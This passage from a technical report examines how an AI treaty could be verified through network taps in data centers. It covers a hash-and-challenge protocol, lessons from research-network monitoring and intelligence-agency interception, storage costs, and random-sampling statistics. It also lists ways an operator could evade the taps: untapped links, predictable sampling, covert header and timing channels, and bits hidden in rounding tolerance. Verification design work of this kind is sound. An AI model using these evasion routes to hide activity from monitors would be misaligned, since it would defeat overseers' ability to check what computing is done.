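The most detailed protocol for AI data centers, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), uses separate devices of this kind, but they forward the traffic as well as record it. The paper proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for all links between a data center and the outside world, and concentrates on language models that answer customers' requests. As in the research note, the Verifier receives only fingerprints (hashes) of the traffic, and the Prover keeps the originals.

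Requests usually arrive at the data center encrypted, and the operator's gateway decrypts them. The device sits just behind the gateway, where it can read the decrypted requests. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device fingerprints the encrypted version and the Prover saves the keys so a checking facility can decrypt the data later. Cankaya points out in a research note that this fails if the keys exist only inside secure hardware that hides them even from the operator.

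To limit messages hidden in spare header fields and packet timing, the device overwrites the fields with random values that neither side controls alone and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The device then computes a hash of the packet contents, leaving out the headers. A hash can be reproduced only from exactly the same data, and operators rarely keep packet headers for long. If the hash included them, an honest Prover often could not show what the device had recorded.

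In the research note, the tap also timestamps each record and signs it with a secret key before it enters a log. The signature lets the Verifier detect a record forged or changed in transit. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the hashes go to the Verifier over a dedicated fiber and a copy goes to the Prover, so each side can record the arrival time itself. The Prover can also recompute the hashes from its own data to check that nothing else is leaving on that fiber.

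The Verifier stores the hashes, and the Prover stores the requests, the answers and everything else that went into them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the volume for 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. They assume the least efficient format in common use, which sends each token in its own packet with about 200 bytes of text around it. The Prover would then have to keep about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. Hard drives for this would cost around €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. That figure covers only the drives, but more compact formats would greatly reduce the volume.

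With a separate hash for every packet, the Verifier would have to store about 200 petabytes a year. One hash for every 150 packets would reduce this to about 1.3 petabytes. Larger groups take more work to check, because checking one hash means checking everything in its group. A single hash for a month of traffic would take almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work.

Very small groups also endanger the Prover's secrets. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but the Verifier could guess the contents, hash each guess and look for a match. A language model's vocabulary might have 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the Verifier could compute every possible hash in advance and read every answer.

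Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a sequence must be to prevent this. They assume that the attacker has a chip as fast as those used for bitcoin mining, and that about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point in the text. The attacker could then try every plausible sequence of just under seven tokens in a month. They therefore suggest at least ten tokens per packet, or one hash for every 100 packets.

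Stock phrases, such as a standard refusal, would be easier to guess than this calculation implies. A simple remedy would be to add extra data, called a salt, before hashing. ETSI's X1 standard already has an option to hash target identifiers with a salt. In a treaty tap, the salt would have to stay secret from the Verifier until the Prover answered a challenge.

### Answering a challenge

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. A customer's request produces an answer of 120 tokens, and the next request produces an answer of 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The other 40 tokens go into the next hash. The Prover knows where each hash starts and ends because the device's design is public, and it keeps an index of which requests and answers went into which hash.

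Later, the Verifier picks the first hash and challenges the Prover to account for it. The Prover looks it up in the index and sends both requests, both answers and the positions of the tokens to a protected facility. The Verifier sends the facility the hash. The facility rebuilds the 150 packets and computes their hash. If the two hashes match, the rebuilt packets are the ones that crossed the link.

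To check where the answers came from, the facility also runs the declared model on the same requests and compares the answers. Small differences in how chips round and add numbers can change a model's output, so the Prover has to record the conditions of the original run, including the software version, the random seeds and which requests the chips processed together. Many systems can already reproduce their output exactly on the same hardware under the same conditions. A last stage would check whether the work complied with the treaty. Throughout, the Verifier should learn the results without seeing the data.

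The Verifier can challenge a random sample of hashes rather than every one. According to Cankaya and colleagues, if 0.1 percent of records were falsely reported, 3,200 random challenges would have about a 96 percent chance of detecting it.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that after enough successful challenges, the Verifier can be confident that the Prover ran no hidden workloads, because its chips would have had no spare time for them. This follows only if the declared work would have kept the chips busy. If the declared work used half of a data center's capacity, every challenge could succeed while the other half trained an undeclared model, as long as the results stayed inside the building or left by a route that the device doesn't record. They accept that the protocol needs separate checks on how much computing the chips do, such as taps on the internal network.

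The protocol also relies on parts the paper leaves to others, including the protected facility and the physical monitoring that would rule out other ways to communicate with the data center. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical link at the edge of a data center. They note that other engineers have built the main components separately and run them at high speed, so the larger uncertainty is probably whether the whole system would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

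### Named targets and complete records

The table matches the parts of a wiretap to their closest equivalents in the hash-and-challenge protocol.

| Task | Lawful interception | Hash-and-challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | Warrant sent over HI1 | Treaty provisions, then a challenge for particular records |
| Configure | Administration function sends tasks over X1 | Both sides agree on fixed settings |
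| Capture | Points of interception copy the target's traffic | Gateway devices process all traffic on the covered links |
| Record metadata | X2 | Timestamps, plus packet headers in the research note's version |
| Record content | X3 | Hashes; the Prover stores the originals |
| Link record to request | LIID, with the XID inside the network | The challenged hash, with the Prover's index |
| Prepare for delivery | Mediation functions | The Prover retrieves the data behind the hash |
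| Deliver | HI2 and HI3 to the police monitoring facility | Hashes to the Verifier; originals to the protected facility |
| Examine | Police read or listen | The facility checks the data and reports the result |

Telephone networks keep orders, metadata and content on separate interfaces, so an operator can deliver call records without content when the warrant allows nothing more. The same separation would be useful in a data center under a treaty, because the Prover could inspect each connection and confirm that it carries only what the treaty permits. A tap that records everything doesn't need a list of targets, so the connection for orders could be much simpler than X1, or even absent. That would also leave the Verifier fewer ways to send something harmful into the Prover's network.

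The Prover could perform mediation, as the operator does in a wiretap, provided that the data is hashed first. The Prover could then store and reorganize the data however it liked, and any change to the contents would cause a challenge to fail. If the Prover handled the data before it was hashed, it could alter or omit parts of it, and the hash would match only what the Prover had chosen to show the Verifier.

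Published formats matter more for a treaty than for a wiretap. A police analyst can probably make sense of a call record with a field in the wrong place, but the same error would make an honest Prover fail a challenge. The parties would also need a way to change the format and still be able to check old records. ETSI supports an old major version of X1 for two years after publishing its successor, and the parties to a treaty would have to support each version for at least as long as the Prover must keep its records.

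Treaty taps can't select traffic the way wiretaps do. A task on X1 begins with a target, and the device can ignore everyone else's traffic. An LIID identifies the warrant a record belongs to, but it can't be used to detect missing records. In treaty verification, the missing records may be the ones that would show a violation. The Verifier therefore needs either hashes that include every packet on a covered link exactly once, or a random sample that the Prover can't predict. If the Verifier used a filter like those in an HI1 order, the Prover would know which traffic it could misuse without being detected.

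The hash-and-challenge protocol lets the Verifier choose what to examine after the traffic has passed. Police cannot use real-time phone interception to recover calls made before the operator activated it, but a Verifier could challenge records of past traffic for as long as the treaty required the Prover to keep them. The compute fabric carries too much data to store, so a tap there would still have to sample the traffic as it passed.

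Like a warrant, a challenge gives access to particular data, but a warrant normally requires grounds for suspicion. If a treaty required the same for challenges, a Prover that avoided suspicion could expect its false records to go unchecked. The Verifier would therefore need the right to challenge records at random, without giving a reason.

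## How links of 100 Gb/s and above are monitored

A treaty tap has to keep up with very fast links, whether it hashes every packet or only a random sample. Universities and research networks have monitored links of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) since at least 2015, and some have published what their equipment caught and missed. Their monitors keep up because internet traffic divides easily into many small parts, most of which a monitor can ignore. Traffic between the accelerators of an AI cluster doesn't divide easily in this way, and a monitor can't ignore most of it.

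### Nanoseconds per packet

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes. The preamble that lets the receiver synchronize and the gap before the next frame take up as much time on the link as another 20 bytes, for a total of 84 bytes, or 672 bits. At 100 Gb/s, 672 bits take 6.72 nanoseconds, so almost 149 million frames can arrive every second. At 400 Gb/s a frame can arrive every 1.68 nanoseconds, and at 800 Gb/s every 0.84.

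A processor core running at 3 GHz has about 20 clock cycles for each of these packets at 100 Gb/s and 2.5 cycles at 800 Gb/s. Fetching an item from main memory takes more than 20. Fast monitors therefore do the initial work in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. An FPGA has a slower clock, perhaps one tick every 2.5 nanoseconds, but it takes in a wide block of data at each tick and passes it down a line of circuits that all work at once. One circuit can read the headers of a packet while the next hashes the packet before it.

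FMADIO's *Full 100G Packet Capture*, a manufacturer's specification, claims that the company's system can record 100 Gb/s to disk even when every packet is the minimum size. A server with a capture card can still be limited by the connection between the card and the server's memory. Napatech's *The Challenges of 100G Network Analysis*, also from a manufacturer, says that monitoring both directions of a 100 Gb/s link can require moving 200 Gb/s into memory, but that a third-generation PCIe connection carries at most about 115 Gb/s.

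Most packets are much larger than the minimum. On Stanford University's network in 2022 the average was 895 bytes, which gives a monitor about 73 nanoseconds per packet at 100 Gb/s. AI fabrics typically use packets of around 4,000 bytes, so a monitor has about 80 nanoseconds per packet even at 400 Gb/s, and by this measure an AI fabric is no harder to monitor than a campus. But a treaty tap has to cope with the worst case, because the Prover controls the size of its packets and could send a flood of tiny ones to overload a tap designed for the average.

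### Sharing the light

The monitoring chain usually begins with an optical splitter, which takes some of the light that the receiver at the far end of the link needs. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB), and the losses along the fiber add up. A loss of 3 dB halves the light, and 10 dB leaves a tenth of it.

A common type of 400 Gb/s link over single-mode fiber tolerates a total loss of about 3 dB. By Cankaya's figures, four connectors use up 1.4 dB of this, and 100 meters of fiber uses almost none. A splitter that diverts 10 percent of the light adds about 0.75 dB of loss, including losses from its imperfections and from the splices that join it to the fiber. That leaves about 0.8 dB in reserve.

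Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers, where the received light varied widely and some links were already weak. Adding even half a decibel of loss to links across such data centers would measurably increase failures. A brief interruption can disrupt a training job on many chips, so Cankaya prefers to divert only 5 percent of the light where possible.

That makes the copy harder to read. At the signaling rate of current 400 Gb/s links, the strongest transmitters deliver about twice as much light through a 10 percent split as a good laboratory receiver needs, and the weakest deliver slightly too little. With a 5 percent split, even the strongest deliver slightly too little, so the tap needs a more sensitive type of detector, which manufacturers already sell for long-distance links. At double that signaling rate, which Cankaya expects in 1.6 terabit links, the tap would probably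 also need an optical amplifier. Nobody has yet shown that the amplified signal would be clean enough to read.

All of this assumes single-mode fiber, whose core is so narrow that light can take only one path. Multimode fiber has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers, so operators often use it for short links inside a group of racks. These links have less light to spare. Cankaya finds that they can tolerate a splitter only if it takes 5 percent of the light and the cable runs directly from one machine to the other, without the usual patch panels. No suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength they use.

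Google's TPU pods use single-mode fiber but send light in both directions along the same strand. A tap would have to separate the two directions, which loses more light, and Google's optical switches already account for much of the loss the link can tolerate. A tap on copper would have to receive the electrical signal, clean it up and send it on, which adds about 60 nanoseconds at each hop with current chips.

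Single-mode fiber is becoming more common because multimode fiber is reaching its limits at higher speeds. If an agreement is signed several years from now, splitters will probably be able to tap more links than they can today, at least outside the copper-wired racks.

### Dividing the flows at Berkeley Lab

In January 2015, Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that exchanges very large files with other institutions, switched on a monitor to detect break-ins over its 100 Gb/s internet connection. *100G Intrusion Detection* (Stoffer, Sharma and Krous, 2015) describes how the monitor worked.

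The analysis program was Bro (now called Zeek), which reconstructs conversations between computers and checks them for signs of attack. The engineers planned for about 1 Gb/s per copy of Bro, so they needed many copies. Bro has to follow each conversation from beginning to end, so all the packets in a conversation had to reach the same copy. To arrange this, a switch computed a hash from five header fields: the two computers' addresses, the port numbers that identify the programs at each end, and the protocol. Packets with the same five values form a flow and have the same hash, so they all went to the same copy. The engineers chose a hash that also gives replies the same value as requests.

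The switch divided the traffic among five ordinary servers, and the network card in each server divided it again among ten copies of Bro. The 50 copies exchanged information because each might receive only a few of the packets from an attacker probing the whole site.

This gave the monitor a theoretical capacity of 50 Gb/s, half the speed of the link. Traffic stayed well below that, at 2–3 Gb/s sustained with peaks of up to 24 Gb/s, but the monitor still lost about 0.05 percent of packets on average and 3–4 percent at the worst moments. Bro estimated these losses using TCP, a protocol that numbers the bytes sent over a connection so that the receiver can request any that go missing. Bro counted large gaps in the monitor's copy of the traffic as lost packets.

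The engineers reduced the load further with a technique called shunting. A few huge file transfers made up most of the traffic, and the laboratory considered them harmless. When Bro recognized one, it instructed the switch to stop copying the data but to keep sending the packets that open and close the connection, so Bro could still record the transfer's duration and size. In one case, Bro read the first 150 megabytes of a download and skipped the rest. During a period of heavy transfers, shunting cut the traffic copied to Bro from about 10 Gb/s to 1 Gb/s, so Bro fully inspected only about a tenth of the data.

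Treaty inspectors would need to examine the huge transfers, because a copied model or a batch of gradients would look like any other bulk transfer.

### Discarding early

Wan, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Retina*, monitored traffic at more than 100 Gb/s on a single server with standard network cards. Their software, also called Retina, keeps only the traffic needed to answer a specific question, such as how much data people receive from Netflix, and discards the rest as soon as it can.

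Retina filters traffic in stages. The network card drops packets with the wrong protocol, and software then checks the remaining headers more closely. Once the opening packets of a connection show what kind of connection it is, Retina drops the unwanted kinds. It then reads the server's name from the start of an encrypted connection, where the name is still visible, and drops the connection if the name doesn't match. It runs the computationally intensive analysis only on the connections that remain.

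Wan and colleagues tested Retina on live traffic from Stanford's campus. One link rarely carried more than 75 Gb/s, so they fed the server the same traffic twice. They then diverted more and more of it away from the processor until the server lost no packets for five minutes. With two cores, Retina could receive more than 162 Gb/s without analyzing it. With eight, it could extract the opening exchange of every encrypted web connection at over 160 Gb/s. It began to lose packets when the analysis took more than 100,000 clock cycles per packet.

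In a test that looked for Netflix video, 35.4 percent of packets passed the header checks, and Retina reordered 1.54 percent so it could read them. The analysis ran for about two packets per million. Wan and colleagues point out that discarding packets early would help much less on a link that carried mostly Netflix.

The number of flows matters too, because a monitor needs memory for each one. In a test with artificial traffic, *Advancements in Traffic Processing Using Programmable Hardware Flow Offload* (2024) found no packet loss at 80 Gb/s with 16 cores. At a higher packet rate, moving part of the work to the network card prevented loss with one million flows, but reduced it by only about a quarter with ten million.

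### Recording only headers

CAIDA, a research center at the University of California San Diego, records traffic on a 100 Gb/s backbone link and makes the recordings available to other researchers as its *Anonymized Two-Way Traffic Packet Header Traces*. It has typically recorded one hour a month since April 2024. Its monitor removes the contents of every packet and keeps the headers, with timestamps precise to the nanosecond. CAIDA then disguises the addresses.

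An hour of packet headers takes up about 600 gigabytes, according to Yulaeva (2025), in *New Developments in 100 GB Anonymized Passive Traces*. Complete packets would take far more space. CAIDA's *Acquire and Deploy 100GB packet capture monitor*, a hardware plan, lists eight drives totaling 12.8 terabytes for captured data. Traffic in one direction of a full 100 Gb/s link would fill them in about 17 minutes. CAIDA publishes each recording's packet count, data rate and average load, but Yulaeva's list of these statistics does not include packet loss.

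ESnet, the network that connects US national laboratories, records packet headers continuously. In its High-Touch system, routers copy the first 128 bytes of every packet that enters or leaves through selected ports at the network's edge. FPGA cards timestamp the copies, sort them into flows and pass the results to a server. Installation in the live network began in late 2022, according to ESnet's *2022 Applied Research Activities*. By October 2023, ESnet (2023) reported equipment at 42 locations and nearly complete coverage of the network's edge, apart from some ports it excluded for security reasons.

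Packets of scientific data average about 1,500 bytes, so a full 100 Gb/s link carries about 8 million a second. The first 128 bytes of each packet add up to only 8.4 Gb/s, but they still give far more detail than ordinary monitoring. According to ESnet, they yield 1–8 million records a second for one interface, compared with 6,500 for NetFlow, a common way of summarizing flows.

| System | Traffic | Equipment | Packet loss | What it inspects |
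|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2015 | 2–3 Gb/s, with peaks of 24 | Two switches, five servers | 0.05% on average, 3–4% at peaks | Whole conversations, except bulk transfers |
| Retina, 2022 | Over 160 Gb/s in tests | One server | None for five minutes at the highest rates reported | Only traffic that matches a question |
| ESnet High-Touch, from 2022 | Nearly all traffic at the network's edge | Routers, two FPGA servers per site | Design copies every packet | First 128 bytes of each packet |
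| CAIDA, from 2024 | One 100 Gb/s backbone link | Servers with a capture card | Not in the published statistics | Headers, for one hour a month |

### The step to 400 Gb/s

In November 2024 the carrier upgraded the link that CAIDA was monitoring, between Los Angeles and San Jose, to 400 Gb/s. The monitor could not handle the new speed, so CAIDA moved it to a 100 Gb/s link between Los Angeles and Dallas. Another backbone link will usually serve researchers just as well, but a Verifier can't switch links this way, because the link its tap can no longer handle may be the one carrying the undeclared work.

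Faster equipment is on sale. In April 2026 Cankaya listed capture cards from Napatech that handle two streams of 200 Gb/s, supposedly without loss, and taps from another manufacturer for links of up to 400 Gb/s. Cankaya also estimates that reading headers and hashing contents at 400 Gb/s would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. These are product specifications and calculations, which are weaker evidence than Berkeley Lab's measurements on a working network. They do suggest that hashing is an easier problem than getting enough light to the tap and handling the total volume of traffic.

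### Few flows and full links

Existing methods should be able to monitor the uplinks of an AI data center. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs answering users' questions produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes for each token and its packaging, that is 0.77 Gb/s, and a data center with 200,000 GPUs would send roughly 600 Gb/s in total. This traffic consists of many separate requests and answers, much like a carrier's. It can tolerate a short delay, so a tap that forwards the packets can hold them back if necessary. A tap on a splitter can't delay the traffic, so it loses whatever it can't process in time.

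In the compute fabric, the same 256 GPUs might have links to other units with a combined capacity of 204.8 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the traffic on their uplink.

This traffic also comes in fewer and larger flows. Chips that average their gradients exchange data with the same few partners at every step, so one flow may fill an entire link. Berkeley Lab's method would send that whole flow to a single copy of Bro, at 400 times the rate that the engineers planned for. But a treaty tap doesn't need to follow conversations, so it could send successive groups of packets to different circuits for hashing, even if they belong to the same flow. Having few flows would also save memory.

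Timing is a more serious problem, because the traffic peaks in a training run coincide, while those on a carrier's network tend to fall at different times because thousands of users start and stop independently. Suppose 64 chips share one copy of a model that produces 200 gigabytes of gradients per step. To average these with the other copies' gradients, each chip has to send around 6 gigabytes, which takes an eighth of a second at 400 Gb/s. If a step lasts two seconds, this exchange uses only about 6 percent of the link's capacity on average, but it fills every link involved for that eighth of a second. Operators can start the exchange while the chips are still calculating, which makes the peak longer and lower, but it still comes at the same time on every link. Tap equipment sized for the average would fail on all of them at once.

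A treaty could deal with this on the storage fabric by limiting how the Prover uses its links. Cankaya cites figures from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose storage traffic averages about 3 gigabytes a second and peaks at about 40. If the Prover agreed never to fill all of its storage links at once, several units could share one set of tap processors, and the taps could check that the Prover complied. The same rule on the compute fabric would slow training, because the chips there have to communicate at the same time.

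### The effect of lost packets

A loss of 0.05 percent hardly matters for detecting break-ins, since an attacker usually leaves more than one trace. It matters more for a tap that uses hashes, because one missing packet changes the hash of its whole group. If packets went missing at random at Berkeley Lab's average rate, about 7 percent of hashes covering 150 packets would be wrong, and at a loss of 3 percent, 99 percent would be. Real losses tend to come in bursts and would spoil fewer groups, but they could still make an honest Prover fail many challenges and let a dishonest one blame its failures on the tap.

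The tap therefore has to record its own losses. Estimating them from the numbering in packet headers, as Bro did, is risky when the Prover writes the headers. A safer method is to count packets when they reach the tap's receiver and again after hashing, and to mark any group where the two counts differ. The Verifier could then ignore the marked groups, as long as they were rare and the Prover couldn't cause them on purpose.

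### Sampling blocks of numbers

Retina can discard packets early because most are clearly irrelevant to the question being studied. On a compute fabric, nearly every packet carries part of a tensor, a large block of numbers such as gradients or activations. A declared gradient looks no more or less suspicious than an undeclared one, so the tap cannot safely discard either.

Recording headers, as ESnet does, would show which chips exchanged data, when and how much. That could reveal the regular bursts of a training run, but not which model was being trained. With packets of about 4,000 bytes, recording the first 128 bytes of each would still produce more than 6 terabits per second for a 256-GPU unit at full load, so the taps would have to reduce these records to totals for each flow.

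Cankaya instead proposes putting a splitter on every link between units and running all the copies to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen copy at a time to a bank of FPGAs. If the taps recorded 0.01 percent of the fabric's capacity, they would have to process about 20 Gb/s, roughly a twentieth of the traffic on one full 400 Gb/s link. The Prover would label each tensor with its job, training step and position in the model, and the Verifier would have the declared calculation repeated to see whether it produces the same numbers. Because the labels come from the Prover, they only help the Verifier find the right calculation.

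Small samples can be enough because a tensor is distinctive. One block of gradients depends on the model and on all the training examples in its batch, so an unrelated calculation would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers. If an undeclared job made up 1 percent of the traffic on the tapped links, 300 independent random samples would have a 95 percent chance of including some of it. The splitters divert the same share of light whether or not the switch has selected their link, so the Prover can't tell from its own signal when the FPGAs are recording a link.

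## What monitoring systems keep and what they discard

A wiretap can keep everything it copies because one person's calls take up little space. Standard digital telephony uses 64 kilobits per second in each direction, so an hour of conversation fills about 58 megabytes, and 10,000 hours would fit on one hard drive. Backbone monitors and treaty taps copy far more than anyone can store, so they have to discard most of it. The rule for what to discard determines what an investigator can find later.

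### Tempora's buffer

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, collected traffic from fiber-optic cables through a program called Tempora. Newspapers reported in 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the program kept the content of communications for days and the metadata for weeks. During that time, analysts could look up someone they had not known about when GCHQ collected the traffic.

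It is unclear how much of the internet GCHQ covered. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), which oversees the agencies, described bulk interception as three stages of filtering, targeting and selection, beginning with the choice of links. It said GCHQ could in theory access a small percentage of about 100,000 "bearers", the channels that fiber-optic cables carry. Limited resources kept the real number lower, and the agency collected only part of the traffic on the bearers it accessed. But the committee redacted all the percentages, as Just Security, a website on national security law, pointed out. Channel 4 News' *Does GCHQ really only use ‘a fraction’ of its data?* found the committee's account confusing, because GCHQ had set itself targets for how many gigabytes it could access and issued weekly updates on its progress.

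Both accounts could be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that GCHQ could access 1 percent of the bearers and that each carried 10 Gb/s. If that 1 percent came to 1,000 bearers, they would still carry 10 terabits a second, or 108 petabytes a day. GCHQ also chose its bearers, so a small share of the links could have carried a large share of the messages it wanted.

The committee offered the low share of monitored links as reassurance. A Verifier would see a gap in coverage, because the Prover could move undeclared work to the unmonitored links.

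A buffer like Tempora's might still be useful in a treaty. For storage traffic, Cankaya suggests that if the Prover can't keep the original data behind the hashes indefinitely, it could keep the data until trusted devices have screened it. The Verifier would then have to issue its challenges before the data was deleted. If a whistleblower came forward after that, the Verifier would have the hashes but no data to compare them with. Unlike GCHQ, a Prover with something to hide would have a reason to want a short buffer, so the treaty would have to set its length.

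### Bundled messages in upstream collection

The US National Security Agency (NSA) filters backbone traffic by selectors, such as its targets' email addresses. This "upstream" collection is part of a program under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers non-Americans whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. In another part of the program, PRISM, the NSA gets messages from internet companies.

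The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US government watchdog, examined the program in 2014. In a passage that appears in Techdirt's *Privacy And Civil Liberties Board Mostly Unconcerned About PRISM Or Backbone Tapping* (2014), the board explained that upstream collection also took in messages "about" a target, which contained the selector in their text but were neither to nor from the target. It often took in several messages at once, because a single internet "transaction" can contain many, as when a webmail page loads a list of emails. If one message matched a selector and one end of the transaction was foreign, the NSA acquired the whole transaction.

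Some bundles contained messages between people inside the United States, which the NSA was not allowed to collect. In October 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the program in secret, found the collection of bundles "in some respects, deficient on statutory and constitutional grounds".

The scale of the problem is known only from a sample. The court put collection under Section 702 at more than 250 million communications a year, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF 2014). Upstream collection accounted for 13.25 million transactions in the first half of 2011, of which the NSA manually reviewed 50,440. According to passages of the court's opinion quoted by emptywheel, a blog on surveillance law, about 90 percent of the sample were single messages and 5,081 were bundles, ten of which contained wholly domestic messages.

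Scaled up, that is about 2,600 such bundles in six months, but the sample contained only ten, so the true number could easily be half or nearly double that. The NSA argued that domestic messages should be no more common among single messages than among bundles. Even if that is right, up to about 23,500 single messages could have been domestic.

The court set stricter terms in 2011, and the NSA later discovered that it had been violating them. According to emptywheel, the agency spent five months looking for an adequate solution without finding one. In 2017 it gave up "about" collection and announced that it would limit upstream collection to messages to or from a target, saying this would keep the most valuable part.

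The NSA's devices handled data in whatever units websites sent it, while the law applied to individual messages. A treaty tap could have the same problem. A challenge about one customer's answer can also bring part of another customer's answer into the checking facility, and a tensor from the compute fabric can mix data from thousands of examples. Unlike the NSA, the treaty parties can choose where each hash begins and ends. They can also decide in advance what the facility does with data it doesn't need.

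### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection has continued because the surveillance court approves the program a year at a time, and the law lets each approval remain in force until it expires. The current approval expires on March 17, 2027. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter, reports that the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case internet companies began to refuse orders.

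*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published in early December, reports that Congress had not decided by November 18 whether to put the renewal into the annual defense bill. Congress also has yet to settle whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. The court's ruling from March bears on the warrant question but remains secret. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites press reports that the judges objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the required approval and records.

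This kind of dispute arises when an agency stores readable messages. Under the hash-and-challenge protocol, the Verifier would have only hashes, which it can't search for a name or a topic.

The lapse is more instructive about how a treaty might end. American companies still have to obey existing orders while Congress debates, but a Prover whose state had left a treaty would probably disconnect the taps and delete the originals the same day. The parties might therefore agree on a closing period in which the Verifier could finish checking past records, though a state that had decided to leave might not honor it.

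### A day's traffic from 200,000 GPUs

Cankaya estimates 600 Gb/s of traffic at the edge of a 200,000-GPU data center. That is 75 gigabytes a second, or 6.5 petabytes a day, and the Prover could keep all of it. Cankaya and colleagues assume a price of €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, so the drives for a year's traffic would cost about €42 million. Their own traffic estimate for 100,000 GPUs implies nearly the same volume per chip, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates start from the output that DeepSeek reported for its servers.

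Cankaya calls 600 Gb/s a minimum, because a data center may exchange bulkier data with the outside world. Cankaya therefore also considers 100 times as much traffic, or 60 terabits a second, and finds that taps could still hash it cheaply. But storing a year of the original traffic would take about €4.2 billion worth of drives. For comparison, Cankaya puts the total cost of xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 GPUs, at about $9.3 billion. An operator with that much traffic would need a short buffer, and one week of storage would take about €81 million worth of drives.

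The compute fabric is far worse. If each GPU has one 400 Gb/s port, the fabric can carry 80 petabits a second in one direction, over 130,000 times the estimate for the edge. (Counting both directions doubles the ratio.)

| What the tap or the Prover keeps | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| All edge traffic | 75 gigabytes | 6.5 petabytes |
| All fabric traffic, one way at full load | 10 petabytes | 864 exabytes |
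| One 32-byte hash per 4,096 bytes of that traffic | 78 terabytes | 6.7 exabytes |
| A 0.01 percent sample of that traffic | 1 terabyte | 86 petabytes |

At full load, the fabric would carry more data in a second than the edge carries in a day. Hashing would reduce the volume by a factor of 128, but one day of hashes would still take up as much space as nearly three years of edge traffic.

Real fabrics do not always run at full capacity, and each hash could cover more data. If each hash covered 150 packets of 4,096 bytes, the hashes would total about half a terabyte a second. But a hash is useful only if someone can produce the original data, which would still total 10 petabytes a second. Cankaya considers it speculative that the Prover could recompute that data exactly on demand.

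Even Cankaya's proposed sample of 0.01 percent would produce 13 times as much data as the edge if the fabric ran at full load. But the Verifier doesn't need to keep a fixed share of the traffic.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share *p* of all records is false, and the Verifier checks *k* records at random. One check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*. All *k* checks miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

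1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues use this formula to calculate a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record with 3,200 challenges. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, *p* is 0.001, and the chance that every challenge misses the false records is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4 percent.

The formula does not depend on the total number of records, provided that number is much larger than *k*, so a data center with ten times as much traffic needs no more checks to find the same share of false records. On the compute fabric, 3,200 samples of 100 megabytes each would fill only 320 gigabytes. A Verifier that took a new set this size every day would collect about 117 terabytes a year.

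The share does matter, because a violation that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks to find. With 3,200 checks, the Verifier would have only a 27 percent chance of finding a violation with a share of 0.01 percent. In its review of upstream collection, the NSA had to find something almost as rare, ten bundles among 50,440 transactions, or 0.02 percent. If the agency had reviewed 3,200 transactions, it would have had only a 47 percent chance of seeing even one.

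Whether 0.1 percent is good enough depends on the agreement. If false records are proportional to undeclared work, 0.1 percent of a year on 200,000 GPUs equals 200 GPUs working all year, or the whole data center working for about nine hours. For the large-scale activities that Baker and colleagues have in mind, a Verifier could probably tolerate that much uncertainty at one site, but less readily if the Prover had a hundred such sites and could cheat a little at each.

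The formula is valid only if the Prover can't predict the checks. This is fairly easy to arrange for stored records, because the Verifier already holds the hashes when it chooses which to challenge, and the Prover can no longer change the records they cover. Samples from the compute fabric are harder to protect, because the tap has to select a link while the traffic is passing. A Prover that learned the selection in advance could hold back its undeclared traffic until the tap moved on, and then even a million samples would not detect it.

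The Verifier shouldn't select the links alone either, since it could choose the moments that reveal the most about the Prover's models. Cankaya and colleagues describe a coin-flip protocol for the random values in packet headers that could be adapted here. Each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and a simple calculation combines them. Neither side can steer the result as long as one of the two numbers is random. On the fabric, though, the combined number would have to stay hidden from the Prover until the sample was complete, and this protocol doesn't hide it.

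The formula also assumes complete coverage. *p* is the share of logged records that are false, and traffic on an untapped cable leaves no record. If the Prover used only such cables for its undeclared work, *p* would be zero and every check would succeed. The NSA's sample had the same limitation, because it could show how many of the acquired transactions were unlawful but nothing about the messages the filters had missed.

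Finally, each check has to give the right answer. When the checking facility reruns a language model, it may have to tolerate small differences in rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits per token. Records containing these hidden bits would pass every check unless the facility could reproduce the original calculation exactly.

Records can also fail a check because of damaged drives or lost packets. If 0.1 percent failed for these reasons, 3,200 checks would produce about three failures at a data center where no one had cheated. The parties would have to agree on how many failures amount to a violation. Allowing more failures would require more checks to catch the same amount of cheating.

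### Counting bytes instead of recording content

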